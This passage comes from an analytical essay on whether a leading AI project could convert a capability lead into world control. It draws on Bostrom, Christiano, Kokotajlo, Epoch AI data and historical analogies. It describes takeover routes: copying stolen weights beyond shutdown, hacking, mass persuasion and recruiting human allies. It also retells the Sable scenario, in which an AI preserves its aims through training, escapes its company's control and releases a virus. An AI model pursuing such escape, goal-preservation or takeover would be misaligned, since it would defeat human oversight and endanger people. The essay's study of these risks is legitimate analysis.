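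Epoch AI's comparison of models that run on consumer hardware comes closer to measuring size. In August 2025 it found that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that scored about as well on standard tests as the world's best models had six to twelve months earlier. Distillation from larger models partly explains this short delay. Small models may be better at tests than at unfamiliar work, so the true delay could be longer.

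Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of running the leading model of the day on tests of science, mathematics and programming rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Tokens got cheaper, but the best models used many more of them. For example, if the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, that score costs ten times as much as the old one did.

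So a machine far ahead of all the others would probably be expensive to train and, at first, to run. Data centres have not shrunk as tokens have become cheaper, because people find so many new uses for tokens that total energy use keeps rising.

### Hard to make, easy to copy

With present methods, training a leading AI system takes an enormous machine, but the trained system can run on one the size of a cupboard. The scale of training supports the gradualist's case, because nobody can train such a system in a basement, and the few companies that can are known to governments, investors and one another. Falling prices also support it, since an ability that only one company has this year may soon be available to thousands of others, which makes it harder for any single machine to stay ahead.

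But the same facts make a powerful system hard to contain. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 1.05-terabyte model in two hours and twenty minutes. The copy could then run on a handful of chips almost anywhere, and switching off the data centre that trained the model would not stop it. The company that owns the model can also put millions of copies to work as soon as training ends, while its competitors may need months to produce something similar.

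Governments that monitor large data centres to control powerful AI would have a good chance of seeing where someone trains the next leading model, but they would be much less likely to find every place that could run it a few years later. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, they would not see the training either.

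## Whether a capability lead becomes control of the world

Whether the first company with a powerful model could use millions of copies of it to rule the world depends on how far ahead the company is and what the copies can achieve outside a computer. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of one chapter of his book.

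This is only the ability to take over. Its owner could be a government or a company rather than a machine, and might never use it. If the owner uses it and succeeds, the result is a singleton. Bostrom (2005) defines this in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would all count. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but a quasi-god is only one possible kind.

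### From a fast takeoff to a single ruler

Bostrom's argument depends on how the leading project's head start compares with the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. The leading project in a technology is typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Suppose two AI projects follow the same path from human level to superintelligence, four months apart. If the path takes ten years, the follower is 97 percent of the way through that time when the leader finishes. If it takes six months, the follower is only a third of the way through, and if it takes three months, the follower has not even started. Progress may also speed up along the way, so a follower that is close in time can still be far behind in ability.

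The winner could then use its superior technology to stop anyone else from catching up. Bostrom also thinks a machine would be more likely than a human group to do this. A government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the gamble, but a machine might be less cautious. It might also have less trouble with disloyal followers.

Christiano replied, in a note published with Grace's summary, that new technologies usually spread because inventors can earn more by selling or leasing them widely. He added that a small group with a better method still does less research than the rest of the world, unless the method is enormously better. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

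The leading companies are much larger now than they were then. A 10,000-fold gain would have made Christiano's team as productive as a $10 trillion one. In 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each on capital goods. A project of that size would need only a 55-fold gain to reach the same level, which makes the jump easier to imagine, but such a company is also too big for governments to overlook.

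One of Grace's readers objected that a project might be able to take control without outproducing the world, by defeating the main armies or stealing what others produce. Christiano thought others were more likely to use force against a firm that had become too dominant, by confiscating its assets. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in ability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. He and Bostrom differ mainly on how likely such a rise is.

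### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could get far enough ahead even if AI progressed smoothly in many places at once. He started from Christiano's own expectation, as he had heard it, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster:

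1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between four months and three years is worth as much as those thirty years.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could keep one by hoarding its discoveries.

For the first step, Kokotajlo pointed to warships. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the ships that replaced them were soon obsolete too. He guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have been about 400 Elo points stronger than the rest of the world combined, which means odds of ten to one in its favor. But no country ever got thirty years ahead of all the others, and the great powers kept each other in check. He put the chance that some AI project would gain a decisive advantage under these conditions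 at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo argued that the leading project can know more than anyone else even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries, because it can use everything other people publish and add its own secret discoveries. He was replying to the common objection that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined.

He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. A project can be ahead by a number of ideas or by a length of time, and when everybody speeds up, the same number of ideas is worth less time. Some invented numbers show the problem:

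| Situation | Ideas the follower gains per year | Leader's extra ideas | Lead in time | Lead needed to conquer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 10 | 30 | 3 years | 30 years |
| Ten times faster, through published research | 100 | 30 | 4 months | 3 years |
| Ten times faster, with every project keeping its research secret | 100 | 300 | 3 years | 3 years |

In the second row, the leader is no closer to ruling the world than before, because the lead it has and the lead it needs have both shrunk to a tenth of what they were. In the third row, the two projects are like cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they speed up, they stay three seconds apart but the distance between them grows, until the leader is far enough ahead.

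The danger therefore depends on how much of the progress happens in secret inside the leading project. Kokotajlo no longer thinks an ordinary technological lead is enough by itself to give a decisive advantage. He still thinks a company that had 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. The gradualist should worry less about how fast AI progresses than about whether developers stop sharing their methods or learning each other's.

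### How large the leads are

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release, but no recent AI model has stayed ahead for long. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, an article in The Decoder based on Epoch AI's data, reports that first place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

A company can lead for longer than any one of its models, although competitors have always caught up so far. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 replaced the company's own o1-mini, and more than six months passed before another company set a record.

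The followers most relevant to a takeover are those the leader cannot control, such as foreign developers and people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, counting an open model as caught up when its score was not clearly lower. If it had to score higher, the lag was six months. Another Epoch AI comparison found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to fourteen months since 2023, with an average of seven.

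The best ECI score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so each lag can be converted into points. The last column shows the same lags if progress were ten times as fast:

| Follower | Lag | Gap at 15 points a year | Gap at 150 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, easier test | 4 months | 5 points | 50 points |
| Open models, stricter test | 6 months | 7.5 points | 75 points |
| Chinese models | 7 months | 9 points | 88 points |

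Epoch AI also measured the gap between open and closed models directly. The gap averaged 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11), which fits the six-month lag better than the four-month one.

A gap of 50 points would be larger than the gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which scores 126, and GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167. Ord expects self-improvement to widen gaps in this way and make it more likely that one developer takes everything. But the last column is based on the assumption that followers stay the same number of months behind, the same assumption that made Kokotajlo's argument fail. If followers stayed 5 points behind, they would trail by twelve days at 150 points a year.

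The true leads may be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show, although poor hosting of the open models may explain part of the difference. In October 2026, the best open model trailed closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

These comparisons exclude unreleased models. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before and its rivals have not sped up, its lead would grow by about 15 points a year. After two years, its rivals would need two more years at their own pace to match the level Anthropic had reached by then. Nobody has shown that this difference in speed exists or that it would last.

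It is also unclear how many points of lead would be decisive, since the ECI measures test performance rather than power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over people with today's AI, but not over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind. All the leader's serious competitors are currently only slightly behind.

### What intelligence cannot do by itself

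A machine could be far ahead in ability and still be unable to do much with it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects AI to transform the world, listed five things that limit the returns to intelligence in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024):

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a certain rate, so some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is.
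- Data may be missing. Physicists have many ingenious theories about fundamental particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very intelligent machine could hardly predict them better than we can.
- People get in the way, through laws, habits and refusal to cooperate.
- Physical laws, such as the speed of light, are unbreakable.

Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not around physics. He guessed that it might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. The limits are therefore compatible with very rapid change, and are a better argument against a takeover in a weekend than against one that takes several years. Some of the limits imposed by people also apply mainly to a machine that obeys the law.

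Idle Words makes a similar point with cats. Stephen Hawking was one of the cleverest people alive, but he could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier. Einstein could use his hands, but his intelligence would not have helped him much against a cat's claws. The talk's third example is the Australian army's attempt in the 1930s to shoot large numbers of emus, which scattered and mostly got away.

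The examples show that a clever individual can lose to a determined animal, but over a longer period people have gained a lot of control over cats. We decide where most of them live and whether they breed, using fences, tinned food and vets rather than persuasion. Australia sent only a handful of soldiers with machine guns against the emus, and could have sent many more if it had cared enough. People may also be easier for a machine to influence than cats are for us, because we understand language and accept money.

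Chaos limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. A machine that measured today's weather a thousand times as accurately as we do could forecast only about twenty days further ahead, and a million times the accuracy would add only about forty days. More computation could not make up for the missing measurements. A ruler who had to foresee every riot and election years in advance would fail.

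But rulers have never needed such foresight, since they can react to events. An unstable system responds strongly to small pushes, which makes it hard to predict but sometimes easy to steer. The essayist Gwern Branwen quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that expresses the hope of predicting stable processes and controlling unstable ones.

Gwern's essay, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, is mainly about another limit, computational complexity. Some problems quickly become impractical to solve as they grow. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through ten cities has 181,440 routes to choose from, and about 60 quadrillion with twenty cities. The argument against powerful AI is that most important problems are like this, so even a vastly better machine could solve only slightly larger problems than we can, and would gain only slightly more by doing so.

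Naam applied the idea to self-improvement. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be about 30 percent less intelligent than the AI that designed it.

Gwern rejects almost every step of this argument. The steep growth in difficulty usually applies to finding a perfect answer in the worst case, while good answers to ordinary cases often take little computation. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest. An AI could also change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they mark the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. Naam's calculation assumes fixed resources, but a capable machine could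 acquire more computers.

The best reply is that computational complexity limits people too. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving the hardest problems perfectly, as long as their imperfect shortcuts were better than ours. Theorems about what no computer can do therefore don't rule out defeat by a computer that does most things better than we do.

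Small advantages can also add up. A player who wins 55 percent of games will win a 101-game match about 84 percent of the time and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9 percent of the time. If conflict with an AI were like a long match, a slight edge would be enough. But a takeover may be more like the 50-step task, in which one mistake causes failure. If people switched the machine off after its first failed attempt, it would need to get nearly every step right.

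### Routes from ability to power

A machine without a body can still get people to do things for it. Millions of copies could talk to millions of people at once, hiring some and deceiving others. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company that takes control of the United States government without fighting it, through lobbying and activism that technology has made far more effective. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken control of the company.

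One of Grace's readers doubted that a machine could learn politics quickly. He looked up 155 government leaders and found that they had first taken office at an average age of 54, and he argued that books are little help in learning how to influence people. His objection is weaker now that language models have learned a great deal about human experience from text, but reading about power struggles is still different from winning one.

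Breaking into computers is a more direct route, and it may not require breaking strong encryption, which would mean solving mathematical problems nobody knows how to solve quickly. Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency rarely attacks the mathematics. It has intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped private cables, stolen keys and exploited bugs nobody else had noticed. A machine with similar skills could steal money and secrets or take over computers to run more copies of itself. But defenders can use AI to find and repair the same weaknesses. Open models are also only half a year behind the leading ones in cyber skills, so an attacker's best methods would not stay exclusive for long.

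An AI that controlled computers would not automatically control territory, and human allies could matter most in gaining it. Grace's readers discussed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in each of which a few hundred men overthrew an empire of millions. Others replied that European diseases had killed huge numbers of people and that many local enemies of the Aztecs and Incas had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with one faction taking the AI's advice.

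This seems right, and it makes the cat examples much less convincing. The Spanish did not need to be stronger than the whole population, because they could use its divisions. But the people of Mexico had never met Europeans before, and they had no other, slightly weaker Europeans to consult about what the Spanish intended. Governments facing a powerful AI would probably have other AI systems to advise them, though those systems might have reasons to side with the first.

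A machine would eventually need factories, power stations and robots to become independent of people. Automated industry could also make one country dominant, even if its machines did exactly what it told them. Tom Davidson examines that possibility for Forethought in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025). Countries that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their shares of world output, but if growth accelerates, the country that starts first gains a larger share.

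If two economies follow the same growth path a year apart, the leader's is 3.5 percent larger than the follower's when output doubles every twenty years, twice as large when it doubles every year, and sixteen times as large when it doubles every three months. The leader could eventually outproduce everybody else without taking anything from them. This would happen only if the follower failed to copy the technology and the leader found enough minerals, energy and land for its factories. Other countries own most of those resources, and they would see the factories going up and could refuse to sell.

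Military power may take even longer to build. *Against racing to AGI* cites Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, strength in war depends mainly on having large numbers of the right weapons, such as drones. Even if an AI can design a drone in an hour, the design is no use to an army until somebody has built thousands of copies. Robots that can build drone factories would shorten the delay, but people would still need time to build the first of those factories.

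Yudkowsky and Nate Soares combine several of these routes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their scenario, a company runs a new model called Sable on 200,000 chips for a night, mainly to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable uses some of the time to plan how to keep its own aims through further training. Later it runs copies of itself outside the company's control, obtains money and recruits human helpers. Eventually it releases a virus that gives much of the population cancer. People then rely on AI to design treatments and on robots to replace dead workers, so they build the industry Sable needs to operate without humans.

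They offer the story as an illustration, and expect a real superintelligence to win in some way that nobody has thought of. Critics such as Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk*, objected that its case depends on a sudden leap in ability that it hardly defends. Without the leap, other laboratories would have systems almost as capable as Sable, and some of them might notice what it was doing. Earlier, clumsier models would probably have tried something similar and failed, which would have alerted people to the danger.

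The critics are right that Sable needs more than intelligence to take over. It has to be well ahead, stay hidden, and keep its copies loyal to one plan. But several AI systems could also take over together. Kokotajlo considers a coup in which many powerful systems form a coalition against the people in charge. No single machine would then be a quasi-god, and the gradualist would be right that the gains had spread widely, but those people would still have lost control.

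### Two earlier leads

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take control of the world.

The United States might not have been able to turn its early lead in nuclear weapons into control of the world. It had only a few bombs in the first year, and bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet air defences. Two of Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have succeeded, and nobody can test either view. One noted that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. He guessed that Stalin would have responded to the destruction of a few cities by overrunning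 the rest of Europe. The other thought that a country willing to strike at once, and to keep building bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, could have dominated the world.

The United States also chose not to try. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more forceful version of the same idea, in which the first country with superintelligence stops all other AI programs and in return shares the benefits and leaves other countries alone. Rivals would have to trust the leader to keep its promise after losing the power to enforce it.

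The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The Soviets had spies inside the American project, but they still had to produce the plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who stole a trained AI model could use it the same day.

Industrial Britain had a longer lead and used it more. It banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but people still took the knowledge abroad. Samuel Slater learned the cotton trade in an English mill, then helped start a water-powered cotton mill in Rhode Island in 1790. Kokotajlo argues that an entire economy leaks much more than one AI project. This is plausible because a laboratory can guard a few thousand employees more easily than Britain could guard its mills.

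| | United States, 1945–49 | Industrial Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Length of lead | Four years | Several decades in some industries |
| Why the lead ended | Soviet research, helped by spies | Emigrants, smuggled designs and foreign inventors |
| What the lead gained | A strong position in negotiations | The largest empire in history |
| What limited its power | Few bombs, and unwillingness to use them | Other great powers with similar weapons |

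The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain still produced only about 9 percent of the world's output in 1870. It conquered places that were far behind it in technology, often with the help of local allies, but it could not have conquered France, Germany and the United States together. This supports the view in *Against racing to AGI* that a leader can dominate those far behind it but not a close rival.

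Nuclear weapons now make close rivals even harder to conquer. A country that trails badly in AI can still threaten to destroy the leader's cities, so a decisive advantage would have to include a way to find or disable nearly all of that country's missiles. A government that believed a competitor was about to gain this ability would have a reason to attack while its own weapons still worked. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have regarded such shifts in power as a cause of war.
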